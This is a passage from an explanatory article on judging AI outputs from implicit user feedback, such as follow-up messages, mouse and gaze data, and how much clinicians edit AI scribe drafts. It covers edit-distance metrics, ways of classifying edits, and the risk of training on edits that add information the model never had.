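The mix of topics also changed. The ratio of good to bad was 2.7 for technical help, 1.7 for multimedia, which is mostly making and analysing images, and above seven for self-expression, which includes small talk, role play and personal reflection. People tend to answer small talk warmly, so the high ratio for self-expression probably reflects manners as well as quality. Over roughly the same period, technical help fell from 12% of messages to about 5%, which would raise the overall ratio even if no response got better. Multimedia grew from 2% to 7%, which would lower it.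 Tracking the ratio within each topic would keep these shifts from distorting it.

These ratios are hard to reconcile with those from other studies. Nam and colleagues found about seven negative turns for every positive one among Google's developers in spring 2025, and Mixtral labelled about 15 complaints for every case of praise in LMSYS. OpenAI's classifier rated more interactions good than bad in every topic, including technical help. Better models cannot plausibly explain a gap that wide, so the classifiers must be counting different things. OpenAI has not published its classifier's prompt, but the classifier might, for instance, count a user who carries on to the next step as satisfied, where the other two would record nothing.

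Chatterji and colleagues checked the classifier against human judgements and thumbs ratings. Both the classifier and the thumbs ratings indicated that users were happier with responses to requests for information or advice than with responses to other requests. The human check was much less reassuring because the annotators often disagreed. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the paper's methods, the check used 149 WildChat conversations, and the kappa between the human annotators was only 0.13. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, the annotators agreed on about 57% of cases.

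People agree too little for their labels to be a reliable check on GPT-5 in individual conversations. A trend across a million conversations can still be informative because random errors largely cancel out, but a consistent error, such as always classifying politeness as satisfaction, would remain in every month's data. The ratios are therefore better for showing that something changed than for estimating what share of users were satisfied.

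### Silence and short conversations

About two-thirds of the million LMSYS conversations were too short to include a follow-up message, as were a third of the conversations in Nam and colleagues' data. The self-selection that distorts thumbs ratings therefore affects follow-up messages too, and a perfect detector would not remove it.

Suppose the first response satisfies the user in 700 of 1,000 conversations. If 20% of the satisfied users and 60% of the dissatisfied ones write again, the developer sees 140 follow-ups from satisfied users and 180 from dissatisfied ones. The dissatisfaction rate appears to be 56%, when it is 30%. But dissatisfied users may give up and go elsewhere. If only 20% of them write again, while 40% of the satisfied users continue to their next question, the apparent rate drops to 18%. The developer cannot tell from the follow-ups which of these situations applies.

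Users who write again often don't mention errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined 100 conversations from 2019 with an older chatbot, in which annotators had marked 48 errors. Users complained or corrected the chatbot in only 11 cases. Perhaps they expected little of chatbots then, and users may complain more now. Still, counting every uncriticised response as a success would have missed most of the errors.

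Session length is also hard to interpret. On a social chatbot, a long conversation may mean that the user is enjoying it. Among developers at Google, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about 10 turns, compared with about 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. Some of that difference arises because a longer conversation gives a developer more chances to say something negative. But it also makes sense that a developer with an unsolved problem would keep asking. A short session may mean that the first answer worked, or that the developer gave up and asked a colleague.

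### Clicks, pauses and mouse movements

When a user regenerates a response, the developer gets two responses to the same request, which most logs don't provide. The click alone is weak evidence against the first response, since the user may have wanted a choice. The user's next action is more informative. If they copy the second response and not the first, the developer has a comparison between two texts the user could see, much like a click on one search result after passing over another.

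Copying alone is also an ambiguous signal. A user may copy one useful sentence from a long answer, or copy a faulty formula to ask someone what is wrong with it. Nam and colleagues point out that acceptance rates work well for code completion, where the user takes or rejects a suggestion, but not for chat, where there is often nothing to accept. For example, a helpful explanation may leave no trace except the time the user spent reading it.

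Dwell time, or how long a user spends on a response, is ambiguous because people linger over confusing responses as well as absorbing ones. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) found that satisfaction was especially low when long gaps between messages coincided with erratic shifts in meaning late in the conversation. The paper attributes satisfaction to such combinations more than to any single measure, so a rule that counts every long pause as a failure would be too crude.

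More detailed records of how users read responses may provide useful feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) argues that chatbots need new implicit signals because users seldom click on the links in chatbots' answers. Its dataset, IFLLM, comes from 59 paid online workers who asked chatbots 1,336 questions about subjects they chose. About ten times a second, the study's website recorded the mouse's position and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. The workers also scored the responses or chose between two shown side by side.

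The researchers then tried to predict which of the two responses a worker had preferred. Reward models that used only the text were right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that used mouse and gaze data, along with simple facts such as the length of each response, was right 64% of the time. Mouse data, which websites can record without a camera, contributed more than gaze data. This advantage depended on the length of the responses. Workers had to scroll through long responses, so the mouse tended to follow their eyes. With short responses, the mouse could sit anywhere, and gaze data became more useful.

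The 64% accuracy is probably somewhat optimistic, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data and then measured accuracy on parts of the same data. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each task, so the data exclude the quick glances and early exits of ordinary use. Even so, some workers read steadily to the end, others turned back partway, and a few hardly read the response at all. They also read the response on the left faster than the one on the right. A developer who learned to interpret viewing time on one screen layout would have to check that interpretation again after moving the text.

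## Measuring how much of an AI draft users change

When a user revises an AI draft, a program can compare the two versions directly, whereas mouse movements need a lot of interpretation. The amount of change is a tempting measure of quality because it covers every draft that someone uses. Much of the published evidence comes from medicine, where AI scribes draft clinicians' notes from the audio of consultations.

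### From two texts to a distance

The developer logs the draft and the final text, then matches them up. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University of California, Irvine, paired the two versions of each note section by section, using copies kept by the electronic health record. If a clinician moves a paragraph to another section, this kind of pairing counts a deletion in the first section and an addition in the second, though no information has changed.

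A program then aligns the paired texts and counts the differences. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* characters of the draft and the first *j* characters of the final text. The program starts from *D*(*i*, 0) = *i* and *D*(0, *j*) = *j* and fills in the rest with

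*D*(*i*, *j*) = min( *D*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, *D*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c* )

where *c* is 0 if the two characters at those positions match and 1 if they don't. The three options are to delete a character, to insert one, and to keep or substitute one. Turning "twice" into "once" takes three edits, because "ce" can stay while "twi" becomes "on".

Translation researchers count words instead. The human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER) comes from the 2006 study by Snover and colleagues with coached annotators:

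HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / words in the corrected text

A shift moves a run of neighbouring words to another place and counts as one edit, however long the run. Snover and colleagues divided the number of edits by the average length of several translations, but a product log has only one corrected text, so developers usually divide by the length of that text.

The score is "human-targeted" because the corrected text starts from the machine's own wording. Comparing the output with an independently written text gives much larger distances. In *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations*, Ki and Carpuat (2024) used machine translations that each contained one marked error, yet these were 75 to 86 edits per 100 words away from independent human versions, depending on the language pair. Most of that distance must have come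 from legitimate differences in wording.

### A dangerous edit and a harmless one

Suppose an AI scribe drafts the instruction "Take 40 mg twice daily" and the doctor changes it to "Take 40 mg once daily". The doctor replaced one of five words, so HTER is 1/5, or 20%, although the draft would have doubled the patient's dose. If the draft was right and the doctor only shortened it to "Take 40 mg BID", using the clinical abbreviation for twice daily, HTER is 2/4, or 50%. An important one-word correction affects HTER even less in a longer text, so correcting the delivery date in the eighty-word kettle email gives an HTER of about 1%.

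Shifts remove some of this distortion. If the doctor rewrites the instruction as "Twice daily, take 40 mg", HTER is 20%, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Without shifts, the same change would require two deletions and two insertions, or 80%.

Developers can also compare meanings or clinical facts. The table compares the two edits using four kinds of distance. The character percentages are Levenshtein distances divided by the length of the longer text.

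| Distance | What it compares | "twice daily" to "once daily" | "twice daily" to "BID" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Letters, digits and symbols | 14% | 50% |
| Word (HTER) | Words and their order | 20% | 50% |
| Semantic | Numerical representations of whole texts | Probably small | Probably small |
| Domain-weighted | Facts, weighted by importance | Large | Zero, if the software knows the abbreviation |

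Semantic distance measures how far apart two texts are in meaning. A language model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the distance is calculated from the angle between the two vectors. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) defined semantic change as one minus the cosine of this angle. In the study, ten junior doctors at New York University improved two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one written by physicians and the other by a tool based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The doctors changed 31.5% of the characters in the AI summaries, but semantic change was only 2.4%. For the physicians' summaries, the figures were 44.8% and 4.9%.

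The contrast suggests that much of the editing was condensing and rewording. The 2.4% semantic change doesn't measure the share of facts that changed, though. Vectors of this kind are good at separating a note about pneumonia from one about a knee replacement, but two versions of the same patient's summary will have similar vectors even if one contains the wrong dose.

Domain-weighted distances are meant to make such errors count for more, but the software first has to recognise that "BID" and "twice daily" mean the same thing. Without that step, counting every word about dose or frequency ten times as much as other words gives the dangerous edit a score of 24% and the harmless abbreviation 65%.

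Cho and colleagues used a dictionary of 71,386 pairs of everyday and clinical terms to recognise substitutions such as "high blood pressure" to "hypertension". The dictionary also pairs "flu shot" with "vaccine", so a distance that treated the two as equivalent would not count the lost detail of which vaccine the patient had. *A Framework to Monitor Editing of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Medical Documentation*, a 2026 paper by Garcia-Agundez and colleagues, combines lexical, semantic and clinical distances. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) describe these distances as coarse proxies for clinically meaningful edits, because they don't show what content changed.

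### How much clinicians edit their notes

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians who volunteered for a pilot created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe in July and August 2024. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports the vendor's editing figures for 960 of them. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a note, and the middle half of notes ranged from 2.5% to 21.9%. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. They left 14.9% of the notes unedited.

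The vendor divided the number of words added, deleted or substituted by the number of words in the final note, which is HTER without shifts. The result differs slightly from the share of AI-generated words that changed, which is how Taylor describes it. If a physician keeps all 100 words of a draft and adds 25, the score is 20%, even though none of the AI's words changed. Cutting a 200-word draft to 80 words gives 150%. Small and colleagues avoided scores above 100% by dividing by the length of the longer text, so percentages from the two hospitals are not directly comparable.

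The Davis physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors, and 68% raised no concerns. If the two samples are similar, physicians edited at least half of all drafts without finding any error they considered worth rating. In an extreme case, the three ear, nose and throat specialists gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they rated, yet the median change in the 21 notes with editing data was 34.4%. These samples are small, but they show how a specialty's habits can lead its doctors to heavily edit drafts they consider sound.

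Interviews support that interpretation. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians said they edited to make the record accurate, but also to add detail their specialty expects, meet billing and legal requirements, and make notes look professional. Editing does not always improve a text. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians revised messages to patients that a diagnostic AI system had drafted, and independent raters considered fewer of the messages ready to send after the revisions than before.

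The Irvine study is much larger, with 71,173 pairs of note sections from 34,726 consultations by 241 clinicians. Cho and colleagues counted medical terms instead of all words. Everyday terms fell by 28.1% and clinical terms by 29.1% between draft and final note. The similar declines suggest that clinicians mainly shortened the drafts. A developer could therefore reduce edit distance by making the scribe write less, even if it made just as many mistakes.

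Counts and percentages of deleted terms can point to different parts of the note as needing the most work. Clinicians deleted more everyday terms from each patient history (18.75 on average) than from each results section (5.26), but they deleted a larger share of the draft's everyday terms from results (73.1%) than from histories (43.5%). Counts reflect the total amount of editing, which is greater in long sections, so the percentage is closer to how much of the draft was unwanted.

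Clinicians also differed in how much they edited. Among the 207 with enough notes to classify, Cho and colleagues found 175 moderate editors, 28 heavy editors and four whose final notes always had the same number of medical terms as the drafts. Those four might still have corrected doses, because changing "twice" to "once" doesn't affect the count. Editing varied similarly in *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes. About 41% said they corrected nearly all of their generated documents, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer.

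*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes from Irvine. The researchers used the Myers diff algorithm, which finds a short series of insertions and deletions that converts one text into another. They found 1,804 edits in 314 sections, or nearly six per section: 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions. Every note in the sample had been edited, so the study can't show how often clinicians accept a draft unchanged.

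### Patient messages and drafts nobody uses

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, published between 2023 and 2025. In live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts, and when they did, they nearly always edited them before sending.

The amount of editing is a poor guide to whether a draft saves time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 primary care replies in which Tai-Seale and colleagues compared physicians who had access to GPT-4 drafts with others who didn't. Access was associated with longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying. In the examples the researchers examined, physicians kept the pleasantries and rewrote the substance, so a count of unchanged words would include the pleasantries in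 the draft's favour.

Some estimates of editing are predictions based on comparing AI drafts with text that people wrote themselves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. The researchers compared AI-generated replies with the doctors' real ones and concluded that doctors might spend longer correcting the AI's replies than writing their own. As with the translations that Ki and Carpuat used, the two texts were written independently, so some of their differences will be in places where a doctor would have left the AI's wording alone.

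Logged edits have the opposite weakness, because a clinician who ignores a draft leaves no edit to count. TechTarget describes a ten-week trial of MedAgentBrief, which emailed physicians a draft summary of each patient's hospital stay every night. Physicians used the summaries in 57% of 384 discharges. If they had changed 10% of the text in the summaries they used, counting each unused summary as completely rewritten would raise the average change to 49%. That would probably be too harsh, since some physicians may never have opened the email, but a developer who reports only the 10% leaves out the drafts that physicians may have liked least. Developers should therefore report the rate of use beside any edit distance.

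### Acceptance and survival of AI-written code

Coding assistants also produce drafts that go unused. Developers of these tools usually track this with an acceptance rate, the number of suggestions programmers accept divided by the number they see. A survival rate is the share of accepted code that remains in the project after a fixed period, such as an hour or a month.

Suppose an assistant shows a programmer 100 suggestions of ten lines each, and the programmer accepts 30 of them. The acceptance rate is 30%. If 210 of the 300 accepted lines are still in the code a month later, the survival rate is 70%, and 21% of all the suggested lines have lasted.

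Both rates depend on choices that have little to do with the quality of the code. If the assistant shows only its 40 most promising suggestions and the programmer accepts 20, acceptance rises to 50%, although the programmer has received less help. To measure survival, the developer has to decide whether a line still counts after someone renames a variable in it or moves it to another file. Strict matching counts these edits as rejections, while loose matching can count a line as surviving even after someone has fixed a serious bug in it by changing a single character.

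Whether code survives also depends on the project, since good code disappears when a company cancels its feature and bad code can last for years if nobody runs it. Programmers have an advantage over clinicians because they can run tests to check whether accepted code works, independently of their first impression.

### What an unedited draft shows

An unedited draft is evidence of quality only if users are more likely to edit faulty drafts than sound ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error. If clinicians leave 20% of the sound drafts and 5% of the faulty ones untouched, the unedited drafts consist of 180 sound ones and five faulty ones, an error rate of 2.7%. If they leave 20% of both kinds untouched, because they are busy or trust the tool, the error rate among unedited drafts is 10%, the same as among all drafts. The developer would see a similar number of unedited drafts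 in both cases, 185 in the first and 200 in the second.

Time pressure makes the second case more likely. Small and colleagues gave junior doctors ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. Senior doctors then compared the edited summaries without knowing which had started as AI drafts. In 26% of 200 comparisons, they judged the physician-drafted summary to have less invented or mistaken content, and in 9.5% they judged the AI-drafted one to have less. The differences were mostly slight, and the edited AI drafts were more complete.

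Small and colleagues interpret the smaller amount of editing as a sign that the AI drafts were better, but in their own study senior doctors rated the edited AI summaries as less accurate. The doctors didn't rate the drafts before editing, so the AI drafts may have contained more errors to begin with. If so, three minutes of editing did not remove the difference.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, can have a similar effect without any time limit. It is difficult to detect in ordinary logs because nobody knows which drafts were wrong. Researchers can address this by planting errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build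 trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The radiologists were choosing a category rather than revising text, so these figures don't show how often clinicians catch errors in clinical notes. Changing a suggested category takes little effort, yet most of them failed to do it. Correcting a plausible error in the middle of a long note requires the clinician to notice it first.

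*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, five removed the false record and the least experienced left it in. One error is too few to estimate how often physicians catch such errors. The audit also found six omissions. When the physicians wrote notes on those cases without AI, they left out the same item 58% of the time, so some omissions may have been too minor for anyone to restore.

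Other omissions matter but are hard to see. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it adds that omissions may be particularly hard to catch, because the reader has to remember something that isn't on the page.

How many errors users miss also depends on what counts as an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes three commercial scribes produced from the same 142 consultations, and found at least one verified failure in 31.3%. Under other standards, the share in a sample of notes ranged from 28% to 97%. Under the strictest, nearly every unedited note would count as a missed error. A developer measuring missed errors should therefore write down the standard before looking at the notes, and limit it to faults a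 careful user would be expected to fix.

Comparing each draft with its user's usual editing also helps. An untouched draft is fairly good evidence that the clinician found nothing to fix if that clinician edits nearly everything, but almost no evidence if it comes from one of the four Irvine clinicians who apparently changed nothing. Taylor recommends watching trends in both unedited and heavily edited notes, because they can reveal a change in how carefully physicians are reading. Edit distance may fall after an update because the drafts are better or because users have stopped checking them. To find out which, the developer can have experts check a random selection of unedited drafts from before and after the update against the consultation recording or other source material.

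## What individual edits show, and when an edited draft can serve as the correct answer

Edit distance shows how much a user changed, but not what was wrong with the draft. To find that out, a developer has to separate the individual changes, work out why the user made each one, and check each change against the information the model had. The same work shows whether the edited text can serve as a reference answer, which the developer treats as correct and compares new drafts with.

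### Splitting a revision into atomic edits

Suppose an AI scribe drafts this note from the recording of a consultation:

> The patient has had pain in her right knee for three weeks. She takes ibuprofen. She had a cold last winter. The pain is due to osteoarthritis. Refer to physiotherapy.

The doctor changes it to:

> R knee pain for three months. Takes ibuprofen 400 mg. No history of stomach ulcers. Pain probably due to osteoarthritis. X-ray shows moderate joint narrowing. Refer to physiotherapy.

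In the recording, the patient mentions the cold, says the pain began three months ago, states her ibuprofen dose and says she has never had an ulcer. The doctor tells her the cause is probably osteoarthritis. Neither mentions the X-ray, which the doctor looked at after the patient left.

*Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on revision, describes the usual way to find the changes. A program divides both texts into units such as sentences, matches each old unit to its new version, and looks for differences within each pair. Mistakes in the early steps carry through to the later ones. If the program fails to match the two opening sentences about the knee, it will report one deleted sentence and one new one instead of the correction from weeks to months.

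Even with perfect matching, the program groups changes by where they are, not by why the doctor made them. For example, the doctor's rewrite of the opening sentence corrected the duration and also made the style more clipped. Jeong and colleagues therefore define an atomic edit as the smallest change attributable to a single intention. Changes a clinician makes for the same reason belong to one atomic edit, even if they are far apart. If the draft had named the wrong knee in two places, correcting both would count as one atomic edit.

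The number of edits depends on what counts as one edit. Guo and colleagues grouped the 1,804 word-level changes in their 200 notes into 713 "edit units", each the smallest run of sentences that contained a change, and gave each unit as many labels as applied. Splitting the same notes into atomic edits would give a third number, so a developer can't compare edit counts from two studies without checking what each study counted.

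### Inferring the intention

The two texts show what changed, but someone has to infer the reason. Jeong and colleagues used GPT-4o to list the atomic edits in each note and write a short, educated guess at the clinician's intention. Guo and colleagues, who also worked without the recordings, acknowledge that they could not tell why a clinician had made a given edit.

*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports what 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, said about edits of this kind. Several changed definite diagnoses to qualified ones. One said that the scribe turned "possibly this" into a firm statement, which is a fault in the draft. Another had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis turned out differently. A clinician could change "due to" to "likely due to" for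 either reason. The recording can help to show which one applies, because if the doctor said "probably" aloud and the draft left it out, the edit corrects an error.

Counting such edits doesn't show why clinicians made them. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced parts of a draft, they added hedging more often than they removed it, and that the pattern differed between vendors. One vendor's AI scribe may overstate diagnoses more than another's, or its users may work in specialties where doctors hedge more.

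### Classifying the edits

Jeong and colleagues classify edits in three ways. An edit is clinical if it changes the medical content, and non-clinical if it changes only the format, organisation or style. It is grounded if the information given to the model supports it, and ungrounded if it uses information the model did not have. It is global if most clinicians would make it to the same draft, and personal if it reflects the preference of one clinician or site.

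They divide clinical edits into five subtypes. A factual error correction replaces something that conflicts with the model's input. An omission correction adds relevant information missing from the draft. Condensation removes true but unnecessary information. A specificity adjustment makes vague or everyday wording more precise, and a confidence-level adjustment makes a statement more or less certain. The knee note contains an example of each.

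| Edit | Type | Grounded? | Likely scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| "three weeks" to "three months" | Factual error correction | Yes, the patient says three months | Global |
| Adding "No history of stomach ulcers" | Omission correction | Yes, the patient says so | Global |
| Deleting the cold last winter | Condensation | Yes, it adds nothing new | Unclear |
| "ibuprofen" to "ibuprofen 400 mg" | Specificity adjustment | Yes, the patient gives the dose | Global |
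| "due to" to "probably due to" | Confidence-level adjustment | Yes, the doctor says "probably" | Global |
| Adding the X-ray result | Omission correction | No, nobody mentions it | Global |
| "right knee" to "R knee" | Non-clinical | Not applicable | Personal |

The X-ray edit shows why the axes have to be separate. Most doctors would want the result in the note, so the edit is global, but no model could have produced it from the recording.

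Older schemes for classifying revisions have categories similar to the clinical subtypes. According to Lan and colleagues, a common scheme separates surface edits, such as grammar and formatting, from edits that change meaning by adding information, verifying facts or simplifying. It doesn't include groundedness, which matters less for a Wikipedia editor, who can look up missing information, than for a model that has to work from a fixed input.

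Deletions need as much checking as additions. If the draft had said "no fever" when nobody had asked about fever, deleting those words would remove a made-up finding, whereas deleting the mention of the cold only shortens the note. A reviewer can tell these two kinds of deletion apart only by checking the recording.

Matching keywords is not enough to show that a transcript supports a draft, either. The Irvine clinicians described a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. A program that searched the transcript for "transplant" would have found apparent support for the draft and wrongly treated the doctor's correction as unsupported.

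### From single edits to named failures

With thousands of labelled edits, a developer can look for recurring faults. Jeong and colleagues converted descriptions of clinicians' intentions into vectors, grouped similar ones, and used a language model to describe each group. They found that this isolated changes in meaning better than working from the notes themselves, which also contain many surface changes. One group might contain edits in which the doctor restored a "probably" or "possibly" that the draft had left out. The developer can then count these omissions and try to prevent them.

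Edit counts need a sensible denominator, though. Guo and colleagues found changes to tests and procedures in 40.0% of their edit units, to medication in 27.3% and to the certainty of a statement in 4.1%. These are shares of the edits, so they don't measure how often the drafts were wrong. Suppose 27 of every 100 edits concern medication, and the developer then fixes a formatting fault that caused 40 of the others. Medication's share rises to 27 out of 60, or 45%, although the scribe handles medication as before. Dividing the number of medication edits by the number of drafts that mention a medication would avoid this.

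The mix of users also matters. Medication changes appeared in 32.2% of the edit units from one vendor's scribe and 22.1% of those from the other's. But 39 of the first vendor's notes came from family medicine and one from orthopaedic surgery, compared with 15 and 14 of the second vendor's. Guo and colleagues did not design the study to compare the vendors, and the difference may come from the patients and doctors rather than the software.

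### How often edits use information the model never had

Jeong and colleagues, most of whom have ties to the scribe company Abridge or to Carnegie Mellon University, examined 30,000 encounters in more than 50 specialties. They looked at the assessment and plan, the part of a note that gives the diagnosis and next steps. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit.

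An LLM-based tagger flagged 57% of the notes as containing ungrounded edits. One of the researchers reviewed 20 encounters by hand and judged 80% of them to be true positives, which gives the estimate of 45.6% (57% × 80%). Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% runs from about 58% to 92%, which would put the share of notes with ungrounded edits between 33% and 52%. The calculation also leaves out any notes whose ungrounded edits the tagger missed. Even at the low end, the problem affects a third of edited notes, which is too many to dismiss as odd cases.

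Scoring a model against such notes penalises it for omitting facts that weren't in the recording. Suppose a final note contains 20 facts, of which 16 are in the recording and four came from the doctor's own knowledge. A draft with the 16 recorded facts and nothing else is as complete as the recording allows, but it covers only 80% of the note. Another model includes 15 of the recorded facts and makes four plausible guesses, two of which match what the doctor added. Its draft covers 17 of the 20 facts, or 85%, so it scores higher because of its guesses.

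If neither model guesses, the missing facts lower both scores equally, so the comparison between them is still fair. The absolute score is misleading whether or not the models guess, because a developer who sees 80% may spend months trying to improve a model that already scores as high as it can.

Ungrounded edits are still useful evidence about the product. If doctors keep adding X-ray results, the scribe probably needs access to the patient's chart, which several of the Irvine clinicians requested. Some described findings aloud during the consultation, such as a rash on the right arm, so that the scribe could record them. Once a doctor does this, or the developer connects the chart, an edit that adds the same information is grounded. Developers therefore need to store the model's input with each draft and judge edits against it.

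### How reliable the labels are

For their later experiments, Jeong and colleagues built a tagger with GPT-5.5. It is given the draft, the final text and all the notes the drafting model had, then lists the atomic edits and classifies them. They compared its labels with clinicians' labels on simulated edits to hospital summaries.

The tagger agreed with the experts on whether an edit was clinical in 18 of 24 cases (75%). Agreement on groundedness was 78% for edits to one model's drafts and between 75% and 80% across all three models tested. The tagger and the experts agreed on whether an edit was global or personal in only 13 of 25 cases (52%).

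That 52% is no better than chance. The researchers chose the sample to split the tagger's labels almost evenly, with 13 global edits and 12 personal ones. Experts who labelled the edits without looking at them would be expected to agree with the tagger between 48% and 52% of the time. Twenty-five edits are too few for a precise estimate, and the sample deliberately included unusual combinations, so agreement on everyday edits might be higher. But the experts also found the distinction difficult. All three experts who saw an edit agreed on this label for 64% of edits, compared with 84% for whether an edit was clinical.

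The low agreement is understandable, because one edit is little evidence of what other clinicians would do. A developer with deployment logs can count how many clinicians make the same edit. Suppose 40 doctors have each seen at least 20 drafts containing "high blood pressure". If 34 usually change it to "hypertension", most doctors evidently want the clinical term. If two always change it and the other 38 never do, the edit reflects a personal preference. The developer should also count across hospitals, since a rule at one hospital can make a local preference look universal.

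### Training on edits as a test of whether they are correct

If edited drafts are correct answers, training a model on them should make its drafts more accurate. Jeong and colleagues tested this with simulated edits, because no public collection of real clinicians' edits was available. Each of three small language models was given a patient's notes from MIMIC-III, a public dataset of hospital records, and drafted the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. GPT-5.5 then revised the draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written for that patient.

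The researchers further trained (fine-tuned) each model on the revised drafts. They also trained a separate version after undoing the edits that the tagger had labelled ungrounded. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Coverage is the share of claims in the clinician's summary that also appeared in the model's summary, excluding claims that the notes did not support. Support is the share of claims in the model's summary that the notes supported.

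| Training text | Coverage | Support | Accuracy score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 90.0% | 3.4 |
| All edits | 33.1% | 75.3% | 1.9 |
| Ungrounded edits undone | 32.5% | 88.0% | 3.3 |

Training on all the edits nearly doubled coverage, but a quarter of the model's claims then had no support in the notes. Undoing the ungrounded edits before training kept almost all of the extra coverage and prevented most of the increase in unsupported claims. A developer who measured only the match with clinicians' summaries would have preferred the version trained on all the edits, despite its additional unsupported claims. Some of the extra coverage came from length, since the average summary grew from 109 words to 280 with all the edits and to 220 with the ungrounded ones undone.

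Another experiment makes it more likely that ungrounded edits were the cause. The researchers undid a random 30%, 50% and 75% of the edits labelled ungrounded, then all of them. Support rose at every step, from 75.3% to 78.3%, 81.1%, 82.8% and 88.0%, while coverage stayed between about 32% and 35%. If shorter or tidier training texts alone explained the improvement, coverage would probably have fallen more.

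Nurse practitioners also compared the summaries for ten patients with those from the untrained models. They judged the summaries from models trained on all the edits to be less well grounded in eight cases. When ungrounded edits were undone, the summaries were better in three cases, equal in six and worse in one. When personal edits were undone as well, five were better, one was equal and four were worse, so the extra filter had no clear benefit. The tagger recognised personal edits poorly, so this filter may have removed useful corrections along with matters of taste.

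To simulate edits, GPT-5.5 had instructions to add everything that appeared only in the clinician's summary. The Qwen drafts grew from an average of 107 words to 305, whereas the real clinicians that Cho and colleagues studied mostly shortened their drafts. Busy doctors also leave faults uncorrected. Experts considered all 25 of the simulated edits they checked reasonable, but that doesn't mean the mix of edits is realistic.

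The size of the effect is uncertain for other reasons too. GPT-5.5 both made the edits and labelled them. When the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 for the labelling and filtering, support recovered only to 83.5%. MIMIC-III may also lack some notes that the clinicians had, so some edits labelled ungrounded may have been supported by those notes. The experiment is good evidence that training on unsupported additions teaches a model to invent information, but much weaker evidence of how much harm a real product's edits would do.

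### Learning one person's preferences

Undoing personal edits makes sense when a developer wants a standard for everyone. An assistant that serves one person could use the same edits to learn what that person likes. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed PRELUDE, a framework in which an assistant infers a written description of the user's preference from past edits, and CIPHER, a method for doing this.

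When a new request arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier requests and combines the preferences inferred from them into one description, such as "brief, with bullet points". The assistant writes its draft with that description in the prompt. If the user changes very little, CIPHER stores the same description with the new request. If the user changes more, a language model compares the draft with the edited text and writes a new description to explain the difference. The assistant's model needs no further training, and the user can read and correct the descriptions.

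Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds each of summarising and email writing, with GPT-4 simulating the user. The simulated user wanted different styles for different sources, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails compared with an assistant that learned nothing. Methods that inferred a single preference for all sources did worse on summaries than that assistant, so even one person's edits to one kind of document are poor evidence of what they want in another.

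A small test with people was encouraging. Three people were told to edit 20 summaries only where they didn't match a stated preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those from an assistant that had been told the preference. Because the researchers assigned the preferences, the test shows that people could recognise the intended style, but not that CIPHER can discover what someone really wants.

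PRELUDE also assumes that the user's preference drives all of their edits. The simulated user was designed that way, but the assumption doesn't hold for the shop employee who changed the kettle's delivery date from 12 to 19 June. If the assistant had misread the order record, CIPHER would still try to infer a preference from the correction, and the result might be that the employee likes later dates. Developers who want to learn preferences from real edits should therefore separate out factual corrections first.

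### Three ways to read the same edit

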